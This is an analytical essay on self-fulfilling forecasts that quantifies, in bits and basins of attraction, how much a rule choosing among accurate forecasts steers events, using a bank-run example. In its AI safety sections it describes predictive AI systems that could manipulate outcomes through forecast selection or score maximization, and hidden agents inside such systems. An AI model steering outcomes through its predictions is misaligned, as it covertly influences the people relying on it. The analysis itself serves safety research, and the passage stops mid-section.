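# Measuring the optimization power of a rule that chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts

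## Forecasts that make themselves true, and the need to pick one

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that makes the event it predicts more likely. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, gives roughly this definition and contrasts it with the self-refuting prophecy, which makes the event less likely. Bank runs are the textbook example. Depositors who read that their bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and if they all do so at once, the bank does fail. Credit scores may work in a similar way. The article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue in a law review that a bad score raises the cost of borrowing and so makes insolvency more likely.

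When forecasts influence events in this way, several forecasts may each come true if announced. "The bank is safe" and "the bank is about to fail" can each be accurate if it is the one the public hears. The state of the bank's books then does not settle which one an honest forecaster should announce. The selection rule is whatever determines which of the accurate forecasts comes out, by design or by accident. It might be a written policy, a coin toss, a quirk of the software or the forecaster's own taste. Since depositors act on what they read, the selection rule also affects whether the bank survives, and one can ask how much steering, or optimization, it contains.

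### Reaction functions and fixed points

A forecast p assigns a probability to each of an event's possible outcomes, of which there are finitely many. The reaction function f gives the probabilities f(p) that the outcomes have once p is public. For a yes-or-no event, p and f(p) can each be a single number between 0 and 1. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, interpret f(p) as the forecaster's own belief about what will happen after the announcement, and they assume that the forecaster knows f. If those beliefs are right, f(p) also gives the actual probabilities.

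A forecast p is self-consistent when f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after it is announced. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. Self-consistent is a broader term than self-fulfilling. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is self-consistent but not self-fulfilling, because announcing it doesn't affect whether the sun rises. In this case f is constant, so exactly one forecast is accurate.

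Social scientists argued for decades over whether anyone could publish a correct prediction of human affairs, since the people involved would read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the positive answer to Grunberg and Modigliani and to Simon, who in 1954 applied Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The theorem implies that a continuous function from the set of all forecasts into itself has at least one fixed point. With two outcomes, the probability f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, so the difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. Because f is continuous, the difference must equal zero somewhere in the interval. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast is self-consistent.

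If f is not continuous, there may be no self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a jam is 50% or more, so the real chance falls to 20%, and crowd onto it otherwise, so the real chance rises to 80%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because f drops from 80% to 20% at p = 50% and never equals p.

Uniqueness takes a stronger condition. Say that f damps differences if two forecasts that lie some distance apart always lead to outcome probabilities that lie closer together, by at least some fixed ratio L below 1:

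|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L |p − q|.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of f. If p and q were two different fixed points, then f(p) − f(q) would equal p − q, and the inequality would make the distance between them smaller than itself, so there can be at most one fixed point. Banach's fixed point theorem adds that one does exist. For example, if an audience moves half as far as the forecast does, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5(p − 0.3), then announcing 0.7 produces 0.5, and only 0.3 reproduces itself.

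If at some point a small change in the forecast causes a larger change in the outcome, this argument fails and there can be several fixed points. Heitzig writes that asking for a self-consistent answer usually leaves several to choose from. That is a judgement about how audiences react, and it doesn't follow from the theorems, because an audience that reacts weakly leaves only one.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

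Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which there are three. A newspaper's AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the published probability of a run, the actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at those values. The expanded form, f(p) = −1.5p³ + 2.4p² − 0.035p + 0.081, confirms this for 0.6. At p = 0.6 the four terms are −0.324, 0.864, −0.021 and 0.081, which sum to 0.6.

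Other forecasts falsify themselves, though not by much. If the newspaper prints 50%, the actual probability is 47.6%; if it prints 70%, the actual probability is 71.8%. Near 60% the public amplifies: the slope of f there is 1.225, so each extra percentage point in print adds about 1.2 points of real risk. At 10% and 90% the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, and the public damps. (Oesterheld and colleagues describe this f as monotonic. Strictly, it falls by about 0.0001 just above p = 0 before it starts to rise, which makes no practical difference.)

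So the newspaper can choose among three accurate numbers, and accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one over another. But a run is nine times as likely if it publishes 90% as it is if it publishes 10%.

### Why a high score is not the same as self-consistency

People who pay forecasters, or train forecasting software, grade forecasts with scoring rules, which turn a published probability and an observed outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect no other report to score higher than what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score lower. The quadratic score, a common example, equals twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the published probabilities. A forecast of 90% for a bank run scores 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98 if the run happens and 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62 if it does not.

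For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, a little algebra brings the expected quadratic score into the form

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms measure how predictable the event is, and their sum is 1 when the outcome is certain and 0.5 for a fair coin. The last term is the penalty for reporting something other than q. If the report cannot affect q, the forecaster can change only the penalty, so p = q is best. In this sense, the score rewards honesty. But when q is f(p), the choice of p also changes the first two terms, and a forecaster that takes its own influence into account can score higher by making the outcome more certain.

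The bank run example shows the effect. The scores below follow arithmetically from its f and the quadratic score, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not give them.

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | 0.594 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

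A newspaper that wanted only the highest expected score would forecast a bank run with probability 1, and the run would then follow with probability 94.6%. The overstatement lowers the expected score by about 0.006, but the extra predictability, compared with an announcement of 90%, raises it by about 0.078.

The same thing happens at almost any self-consistent forecast. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small step away from a fixed point adds almost no penalty, while the change in predictability is roughly proportional to the step. In the bank run, moving from 0.90 to 0.91 adds a penalty of about 0.00003 and increases predictability by about 0.01. The gain disappears only in special cases, such as where f is flat.

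Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for every strictly proper scoring rule. Given any such rule and any self-consistent forecast that gives no outcome a probability of 0 or 1, they construct a reaction function that damps differences and has that forecast as its only fixed point, yet under which some other report scores higher. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, a score-maximizing forecast that gives no outcome a probability of 0 or 1 is almost surely not a fixed point. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and a randomly generated linear f, the best-scoring report under the quadratic score was on average 0.1 from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

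Machine-learning research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence their targets, distinguishes two kinds of forecast. A forecast is performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score when its own influence is counted. It is performatively stable if it earns the highest expected score in the situation it creates, with that situation held fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones, but the optimal forecast is generally not one of them. A pure score-maximizer therefore usually doesn't report a self-consistent forecast, and the question of selection concerns procedures that do.

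The simplest such procedure is to announce a forecast, observe the resulting probabilities, announce those, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Oesterheld and colleagues examine several methods of this type, including gradual adjustment by gradient descent, and recommend them for safety because they are not aimed at any particular fixed point. Which fixed point results then depends, in their words, on "contingent facts such as initialization". The procedure therefore still applies a selection rule, though nobody chose that rule for its results.

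A scoring rule can also select among fixed points. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the public reacts, Oesterheld and colleagues design rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as one likes. They prove that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. When there are several fixed points, the two-outcome rules still favour either the one with the highest probability for the event or the one with the lowest. The forecaster therefore still has a stake in whether the bank fails, even though its forecasts are nearly honest.

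### Predictors that are supposed to want nothing

The choice among accurate forecasts has mainly interested people who hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions. The older name for such a system is an oracle. An oracle has no tasks to carry out and, if it works as intended, no preferences about the world. Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem for this plan because they let a system that only answers questions affect what happens.

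In October 2019, Abram Demski posted a story on LessWrong, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about the worry that a general-purpose prediction machine built only for accuracy could end up shaping events through its predictions.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. They concede that when several predictions would each be correct if made, even a purely predictive AI would effectively be free to choose among them. They want the system to have only one valid answer to each question, because several equally correct answers could let a hidden agent inside it manipulate outcomes. One of their remedies is to ask counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if the system's answer were deleted unread. Heitzig objects that the answer to this question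 describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read the answer and wants to know what will happen then.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the programme, addresses the self-referential question directly. It separates the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a "Scaffold", the surrounding code that decides what to release. The Predictor can estimate what would follow from releasing any number q. The Scaffold then searches for a q that equals the Predictor's estimate given the release of q, which is the condition f(p) = p in other notation. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold is to choose by explicit, audited criteria, possibly with a preference for the safer candidate. If none do, it can take a number that comes close. This moves the choice from the neural network to code that people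 can inspect, but somebody still has to write the criteria.

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why anyone consults a forecaster. He sees the danger in how the system chooses among self-consistent answers. Whatever rule it uses is, he writes, "a lever it could learn to pull". His proposal removes that choice by having the system report a set of probabilities fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues are less worried about the Predictor itself. They hold that influence over events is not, on its own, a reason for it to acquire hidden goals, and they forbid any training signal that would reward it for the effects of its answers. They and Heitzig disagree largely about whether anything inside the system would come to exploit the rule. The more basic question of how much influence a rule has when it picks one forecast out of the several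 that would come true does not seem to have been quantified in published work.

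## Counting optimization in bits

The usual measure of steering comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky starts from the idea that a powerful agent moves events towards results it prefers, so an observer who knows its preferences can predict the result without being able to predict the steps. An agent steers more strongly the smaller the target it hits.

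The calculation requires an ordering of the possible outcomes from better to worse, and a measure that gives each outcome its share of the whole space. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can count them. Optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, so each additional bit halves that share. If an agent gets the second best of eight outcomes, that share is two in eight, or one quarter, which gives 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst 0.

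According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, an introductory web page, an ordering of a system's states can show whether they are improving over time, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which is seldom realistic. Yudkowsky also describes the number as the improbability of the result in the absence of optimization, and later writers on LessWrong built that reading into the formula. They start from a default distribution d, the probabilities that the outcomes would have had if the agent had not acted, or had acted in some standard way. The bits earned by an outcome x are then

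−log₂ d(outcomes at least as good as x).

In this version, 2 bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four, however many outcomes there are. An action can usually lead to several outcomes, so its expected bits are the average of the bits for each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability under the action.

### The three forecasts scored

The figures below apply Yudkowsky's formula to a bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, who do not count bits. Yudkowsky does not discuss self-fulfilling forecasts. In the example, the self-consistent forecasts put the chance of a run at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The forecasts are ranked as someone who wants the bank to survive would rank them. They have equal weight for now, which may or may not be justified. A rule that selects 0.1 scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, because only one of the three forecasts is at least that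 good. A rule that selects 0.6 scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, because two are at least as good, and a rule that selects 0.9 scores zero, because all three are.

Someone who had bet on the bank's failure would reverse the ordering and assign the 1.58 bits to 0.9. Under an ordering by expected quadratic score, 0.1 and 0.9 tie, so either would get 0.58 bits. The number of bits assigned to the same announcement therefore depends on the ordering, and a critic who picks the ordering afterwards can always claim that the newspaper chose the forecast it most preferred.

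Yudkowsky raises this problem with 30 coin flips. Whatever string comes up, some mind might have wanted exactly that string. He answers that a claim about an agent's wants and power must shorten the description of events by more than the length of the claim itself. In the bank run, stating which of three forecasts the newspaper favours takes 1.58 bits, and one matching announcement shortens the description by only 1.58 bits, so a single announcement is no evidence of a preference. If the newspaper covers 20 such banks and prints the lowest self-consistent forecast each time, the claim that it favours the lowest still takes 1.58 bits to state but saves 31.7 bits.

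A high count is also weaker evidence of optimization than it seems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the count to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The commenter pointed out that if every optimizer in some field would reach at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was at work. Similarly, a newspaper following a rule that protects the bank would always print 0.1, so a newspaper that prints 0.6 is not following that rule, even though it scores 0.58 bits.

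### Bits for accuracy and bits for steering

If the newspaper prints whole percentages, it has 101 forecasts to choose from, and all but three would be inaccurate. Suppose we rank the self-consistent forecasts above all the others, and rank the self-consistent ones by how likely the bank is to survive. Then 10% is the best of the 101 forecasts, and printing it counts as log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits of optimization against a uniform baseline.

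Those bits have two sources. Three of the 101 possible forecasts are self-consistent, so finding any one of them takes log₂(101/3) = 5.07 bits. Picking a particular one of the three takes another log₂(3) = 1.58 bits. The bits add because the probabilities multiply (3/101 × 1/3 = 1/101). The total is 6.66 bits rather than 6.65 because the two parts are rounded. We can call them consistency bits and selection bits, though neither is an established term.

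Every accurate predictor requires the same consistency bits, whichever outcome it favors for the bank. The count is 5.07 bits whether the newspaper prints 90% or 10%, and it reflects forecasting skill. Only the selection bits distinguish a rule that tends to save the bank from one that tends to sink it, so quoting 6.66 bits as the newspaper's power over the bank would overstate that power about fourfold.

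The split between consistency bits and selection bits depends on how the public reacts to the forecast. If the announcement has no effect and the true probability is a whole percentage, only one of the 101 forecasts is self-consistent, so all 6.66 bits are consistency bits. If instead the event happens with whatever probability the newspaper prints, so that f(p) = p, every forecast is self-consistent. There are then no consistency bits, and the choice can contain up to 6.66 selection bits. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could try to restrict the use of a model that reports fixed points to situations with a unique, desirable fixed point, where there are no selection bits.

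The division also depends on how exact a forecast has to be. No real forecaster hits a probability exactly, so suppose that an error of up to one percentage point is acceptable. In the bank run, 18 of the 101 forecasts then qualify: 9% to 11%, 56% to 64% and 87% to 92%. Reaching one of these takes log₂(101/18) = 2.49 bits, and picking the lowest of the 18 takes another 4.17 bits. This tolerance moves 2.58 bits from reaching a self-fulfilling forecast to choosing among them.

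Much of that gain doesn't matter to the bank, since printing 9% produces a 9.6% chance of a run and printing 10% produces a 10% chance. It makes more sense to ask which cluster the forecast falls in. But the clusters differ in size, so the number of bits depends on the choice of baseline. Landing in the lowest cluster takes log₂(18/3) = 2.58 bits if each forecast has equal weight, and 1.58 bits if each cluster has equal weight.

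### From the announcement to the bank

Selection bits describe the announcement, which only shifts the odds of a run. We can measure that shift by comparing the probability of a run after the chosen forecast with the average over the three forecasts, (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.533. An outsider would assign a run this average probability before learning which forecast the newspaper had picked.

Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the distance from this baseline in bits. If P(x) is the probability of outcome x after the announcement and Q(x) is its baseline probability, the relative entropy is the sum over outcomes of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). For the announcement of 0.1 it is

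0.1 log₂(0.1/0.533) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.467) = −0.24 + 0.85 = 0.61 bits.

A 1.58-bit choice among three forecasts has thus shifted the probabilities of the bank's outcomes by 0.61 bits. The shift can never exceed 1.58 bits, because the baseline Q is an average that gives the chosen forecast a weight of one third. Q(x) is therefore at least P(x)/3 for every outcome x, whatever the other two forecasts lead to, so the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is at most 3 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1.58. Relative entropy is an average of these logarithms, so it has the same upper limit.

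It would reach that limit only if the other two forecasts never led to any outcome that the chosen one can lead to. If the self-consistent forecasts were 0, 0.99 and 1, the choice of 0 would come close, at 1.57 bits. In the actual example, the bank may survive or fail after any of the three announcements, so the outcomes overlap heavily and the choice falls well short of the limit.

Relative entropy, however, does not depend on the ordering. Announcing 0.9 moves the bank 0.46 bits away from the baseline, even though the move is toward the worse outcome. Expected bits do depend on the ordering. Against the same baseline, survival scores −log₂ 0.467 = 1.10 bits and a run scores 0, so an announcement that leaves a 90% chance of survival has 0.99 expected bits.

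| Announced chance of a run | Selection bits | Expected bits, from the bank's fate | Relative entropy from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Expected bits are also flawed because they count luck as optimization. Even the worst of the three announcements scores above zero, because the bank sometimes survives it, and a random pick would score more. For the same reason, the proof that the choice sets an upper limit applies to relative entropy but not to expected bits. For example, if the forecast cannot affect a fair coin, only one forecast is self-consistent and there is no choice to make, yet announcing it scores half an expected bit for anyone who prefers heads.

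### Problem size and effort

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the number reflects the size of the problem more than anything else, and asked why it should count as a power. The complaint is fair for consistency bits. If the newspaper prints tenths of a percentage point, it has 1,001 forecasts to choose from, and the consistency bits rise from 5.07 to 8.38. They are infinite if the newspaper doesn't round. The selection bits stay at 1.58, because a finer grid adds no new fixed points.

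Selection bits still depend on how many self-consistent forecasts there are. With n equally weighted forecasts, no rule can score more than log₂ n bits. The same rule, always favouring the bank's survival, scores 0 bits when the public's reaction leaves one self-consistent forecast, 1.58 when it leaves three, and 15.8 across ten unrelated banks with three each. Two rules can therefore be compared in bits if they face the same reaction function. A low score when there is only one self-consistent forecast does not show how the rule would choose among many.

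The count also does not measure how hard the target was to find. One reader asked Yudkowsky to compare an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks. If a random pick would be equally unlikely to do as well in either landscape, the number of bits is the same for both optimizers, though the second seems more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was trying to measure effort, which depends on the search method. The same problem can be hard for one mind and trivial for another, and he wanted a quantity that did not depend on the searcher.

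This separation is useful for forecasts because the amount of computation a step takes doesn't show how much it influences the outcome. Software that searches for self-consistent forecasts by brute force has to evaluate f at 101 points, then needs only two comparisons to pick the lowest of the three it finds. Almost all the computation goes into accuracy, but the two comparisons decide the bank's prospects. An auditor who looked for steering by looking for heavy computation would miss them.

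A similar dispute followed John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), which described optimization as compressing the world into a smaller set of states. A commenter, localdeity, objected that the amount of compression is a poor guide to how hard it is to achieve. Anyone can type 100 digits of their choice, which singles out one possibility in 10¹⁰⁰, or about 332 bits. Hardly anyone can bring their wealth to exactly a trillion dollars, though that singles out only one whole-dollar amount in about 10¹², or 40 bits. Similarly, filling the top row of a wall of 100 cubby-holes with ten heavy rocks shrinks the possibilities as much as filling the bottom row, but it takes more lifting.

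Wentworth answered that lifting matters because energy is limited and has other uses, so a full account would include what the same energy could have done elsewhere. localdeity doubted that this would restore the link, since spent energy usually ends up as waste heat with many possible states. Whoever is right about rocks, counting other uses of resources would change little for forecasts, because printing 10% uses no more ink than printing 90%.

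The bits can be counted for the designer or for the software. Yudkowsky observes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue optimized once, by building it, while the machine has to optimize each game individually. Likewise, a designer who decides once that the newspaper will print the lowest of three equally open self-consistent forecasts makes a single choice worth 1.58 bits, while the software that carries out the decision supplies 1.58 bits for every bank it covers.

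### How much better one outcome is than another

Selection bits reflect how outcomes are ranked, but not how much better one is than another. If the self-consistent forecasts were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, choosing the lowest would still yield 1.58 selection bits, although it would lower the chance of a run by only one percentage point from the average. Relative entropy does reflect the size of the change, and falls to 0.0003 bits. A large benefit can also correspond to few bits. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a single switch determines whether the world is saved. Somebody who does not know how the switch is set and forces it to the right position gains one bit, less than the newspaper gains by choosing its preferred forecast.

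When outcomes are uncertain, a worse plan can even have more expected bits. Suppose a failed bank is equally likely by default to repay its depositors nothing, 90 cents on the dollar or the full dollar. A plan that certainly repays 90 cents has 0.58 expected bits. A gamble with even chances of full repayment and nothing has half of 1.58, or 0.79, though it repays only 50 cents on average and few depositors would prefer it.

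*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a critical post from 2024, adds that ranks are hard to combine over time. Numbering the states from the worst upwards assumes equal steps between them, which the post calls "an unjustified hack". Without such numbers, one can find the best, worst or median state of a sequence, but not the average. For example, the ordering of single forecasts does not determine whether a newspaper that prints 0.1 for one bank and 0.9 for the next has done better or worse than one that prints 0.6 twice.

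Yudkowsky allows for a version that uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent's preferred gamble is the one with the highest average. This version measures how improbable it is to find, among all possible plans, one with expected utility at least as high as that of the plan being scored. In the bank run, the plans are the three forecasts, and their expected utilities rise with the chance of survival. The scores are again 1.58, 0.58 and 0, because the count uses the utilities only to rank the plans.

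Wentworth's post appears to offer something stronger, since it turns utility itself into bits. It relies on a fact from information theory: the best code for a known set of probabilities uses short descriptions for likely states and long ones for unlikely states, with a length of −log₂ P for a state of probability P. Morse code follows the same principle when it gives the common letter e a single dot. Wentworth takes a utility function u and builds an imaginary model of the world in which better states are more probable:

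P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z.

Here α is any positive number, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The code length of x is then log₂ Z − αu(x). Since Z does not depend on what the agent does, maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length.

The number of bits depends on the choice of α. If the bank's survival has a utility of 1 and a run has a utility of 0, then with α = 1 the model assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so their descriptions take 0.58 and 1.58 bits. Lowering the chance of a run from 0.533 to 0.1 shortens the expected description by 0.43 bits. With α = 10, the same change shortens it by 4.33 bits. Both models represent the same preferences and lead to the same choice of forecast, so nothing in those preferences makes one figure more correct than the other. Wentworth notes in the comments that multiplying a utility function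 by 0.00001 leaves its preferences unchanged.

The ratio between the values of two changes is the same for every value of α. For example, moving the chance of a run from 0.533 to 0.1 is always worth about 1.44 times as much as moving it from 0.9 to 0.6. An absolute number of bits requires a unit from outside the preferences, such as a limited resource that the agent can trade against the bank's safety. A baseline describes what would have happened without the agent's choice, so the imaginary model, which describes the world as the agent would like it to be, cannot serve as one either.

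## The basin-of-attraction account applied to forecasts

Counting bits compares a finished result with what might have happened instead. In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different definition, in which an optimizing system tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is called the basin of attraction.

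One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, such as 1.0, and repeatedly adjusts the guess to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the guess, the remaining steps will correct the change. Most software would crash or print a wrong answer after such tampering. A team building a house also recovers if somebody removes a wall overnight. Billiard balls do not recover, since a nudge to one moving ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push.

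Flint puts every number the computer can store into the basin of the square-root program. This is slightly too broad, because (x² − 2)² is also zero at minus the square root of two. With small steps, a negative guess ends there, and a guess of exactly 0 never moves. So the program has two basins with a boundary between them, as does the bank run discussed below.

The definition applies to whole systems and does not try to separate an optimizer from the thing it optimizes. Flint grants that some systems divide fairly cleanly into these two parts, such as a robot and the vase it moves. But a tree grows towards its full size and regrows lost branches, although no single part of it controls this growth. Flint compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In the bank run example, the system has to include the newspaper, its readers and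 the bank, because the true probability of a run depends on all of them.

### How small is a small target?

Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin but gives no rule for how much smaller, or for where the basin ends. Flint had argued that a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system, because its basin and target are both the set of states with the water inside. One critic imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The bottle is then an optimizing system if the basin also covers molecules loose in the room, but not if it covers only those already in the bottle. Another critic pointed out that one can add any number of dummy variables to a description and have the system reset them all to zero at each step, which makes the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size.

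In the discussion that followed, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target relative to the size of the basin. A rock that can only stay as it is has a target as large as its basin, so its degree of optimization is zero. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of this ratio would express the measure in bits, although Flint did not write it that way. The measure still requires someone to choose which states to include and how to measure them.

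### Refitting the forecast to the world it produced

Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability of a run that the last one produced. If pₜ is the forecast in round t, then

pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ).

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this procedure is what machine-learning researchers call repeated risk minimization. Oesterheld and colleagues give the conditions under which it converges but do not map the basins of attraction in their bank-run example. Flint does not discuss forecasts. The basins follow from f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

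Whether a fixed point attracts nearby forecasts depends on the slope of f there. At each fixed point one factor of the product is zero, so only the other two factors contribute to the slope:

f′(0.1) = 1 − 1.5(0.1 − 0.6)(0.1 − 0.9) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

f′(0.6) = 1 − 1.5(0.6 − 0.1)(0.6 − 0.9) = 1 + 0.225 = 1.225

f′(0.9) = 1 − 1.5(0.9 − 0.1)(0.9 − 0.6) = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

A slope between −1 and 1 shrinks small errors. Near 10%, each round leaves about 40% of the gap, and near 90% it leaves about 64%. Near 60%, the gap grows by 22.5% each round, so refitting moves nearby forecasts away from 60% even though 60% is an accurate forecast.

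The slopes describe only what happens near each fixed point. Elsewhere, forecasts rise where f(p) − p is positive and fall where it is negative. They rise below 0.1, fall between 0.1 and 0.6, rise between 0.6 and 0.9, and fall above 0.9. They cannot jump past a fixed point, because f increases everywhere except just above p = 0, where its values are about 0.081 and so still below 0.1. Every forecast that starts below 0.6 therefore ends at 0.1, and every forecast that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9.

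A newspaper that starts at 50% would next print 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%, and come within half a point of 10% after 12 revisions. One that starts at 70% would next print 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and come within half a point of 90% after 14 revisions. Newspapers that start at 59% and 61% would first move only to 58.8% and 61.2%, but they would also end up 80 points apart.

This procedure never compares a safe bank with a failed one. Yet each end meets Flint's definition within its own basin, since a disturbed forecast returns to the same end as long as it stays on the same side of 60%. The basins are 60 and 40 points wide, and these widths could also serve as the baseline for the earlier count. If the target is a band one percentage point wide around each end, the ratio of basin width to target width gives refitting log₂(60) = 5.91 bits for reaching 10% and log₂(40) = 5.32 bits for reaching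 90%. A band a tenth as wide would add 3.32 bits to each figure. Like the consistency bits, these numbers mostly measure how exactly the procedure finds an accurate forecast. The lower end gets more bits only because its basin is wider.

Flint also allows a target set with several members, such as the low points of a bumpy valley. If we take both 10% and 90% as the target, the basin contains every starting forecast except 60%. A nudge from 59% to 61% then doesn't affect whether the system reaches its target. If we take 10% alone as the target, the same nudge pushes the system out of its basin, which Flint calls the death of an optimizing system. Both descriptions fit the definition, but only the second counts arriving at 10% instead of 90% as part of what the system optimizes.

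### The basins depend on how the forecaster updates

A forecaster could move its forecast a small step after each round instead of replacing it entirely. The step would go in the direction that would improve its score if the outcome probabilities stayed fixed. Treutlein and Hudson show that this step is a positive multiple of f(p) − p for the usual scoring rules. Small steps therefore move the forecast in the same direction as full refitting, and the bank run keeps the same basins.

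Full refitting and smaller steps can give different results when people react against the forecast. Suppose drivers overreact to a forecast of traffic jams, so that near 50% the reaction function is f(p) = 0.5 − 1.5(p − 0.5). Full refitting from 60% gives 35%, then 72.5%, then 16.3%, moving further from the accurate forecast each time. If the forecaster moves only halfway each time, its forecasts are 47.5%, then 50.6%, and they settle at 50%. Full refitting converges near a fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1, while small enough steps only need a slope below 1. Whether a fixed point attracts therefore depends on both the audience and the updating method.

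Rounding also matters. If the bank-run newspaper rounds each revision to a whole percentage, any forecast from 58% to 62% stays where it is, because the correction is less than half a point. Of the 101 possible starts, 58 lead to 10%, 38 lead to somewhere between 89% and 91%, and 5 never move. Rounding has turned a fixed point that would otherwise repel nearby forecasts into five adjacent fixed points. Flint's critics had this kind of sensitivity to the choice of states in mind.

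A real newspaper also sees only whether banks fail, not the probability that they do. Suppose it forecasts runs for one similar bank after another, and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards 100% after a run and a tenth of the way towards zero otherwise. Treutlein and Hudson point out that updates of this kind match the noiseless update on average. But from 55%, two runs in a row raise the forecast to 59.5% and then 63.6%, which has about a 32% chance of happening. The forecast may fall back later, but the basin it settles in can depend on luck as well as on the first forecast.

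None of these variants gives the newspaper a reason to favour either end. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a reason could come from outside, because developers might try many training methods and keep the one with the highest total score. That search would favour methods that take account of their influence on events, even if each method was supposed to ignore it. In the bank run under the quadratic score, it would favour a forecaster that predicts a run with certainty, since that forecast earns the highest expected score.

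### A rule that reaches the same forecast from everywhere

If the newspaper instead uses software that finds all the self-consistent forecasts and prints the lowest, it prints 10% whatever draft it starts from, even if an editor changes the draft halfway through. The basin is therefore the whole interval from 0 to 1. With the same one-percentage-point target, the ratio gives log₂(100) = 6.64 bits, which is 0.74 more than for refitting. The difference comes from the starts above 60%, which refitting would have sent to 90%.

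Software of this kind could also print 60% every time, if its rule were to take the middle candidate. Refitting reaches 60% only if it starts there. Flint compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot that pushes it there over any obstacles. A rule that holds the forecast at 60% is more like a robot that keeps a ball balanced on top of a hill, a position that would be hard to explain by the shape of the ground.

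But some procedures have no draft forecast to disturb. The software could solve the equation f(p) = p algebraically and take the smallest solution. A commenter on Flint's essay raised a similar case, a program that finds the minimum of a function by setting its derivative to zero and solving. The program seems to optimize without making a series of improving guesses. Someone suggested treating the computer's initial state as the starting point. The commenter replied that Flint's definition requires the target states to be a subset of the starting states, and a computer's initial state may have nothing in common with an answer. For such software, we learn little from the size of the basin of starting forecasts, and we have to disturb something else.

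### Finding out what the result follows

The account suggests changing the starting forecast, then the way the public reacts, then the labels of the outcomes, and checking each time whether the announcement still leads to the same fate for the bank. The version of this test below is worked out for the bank run and does not come from Flint.

To change the public's reaction, imagine more nervous readers, who start to amplify bad news at 30% instead of 60%:

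f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.3)(p − 0.9).

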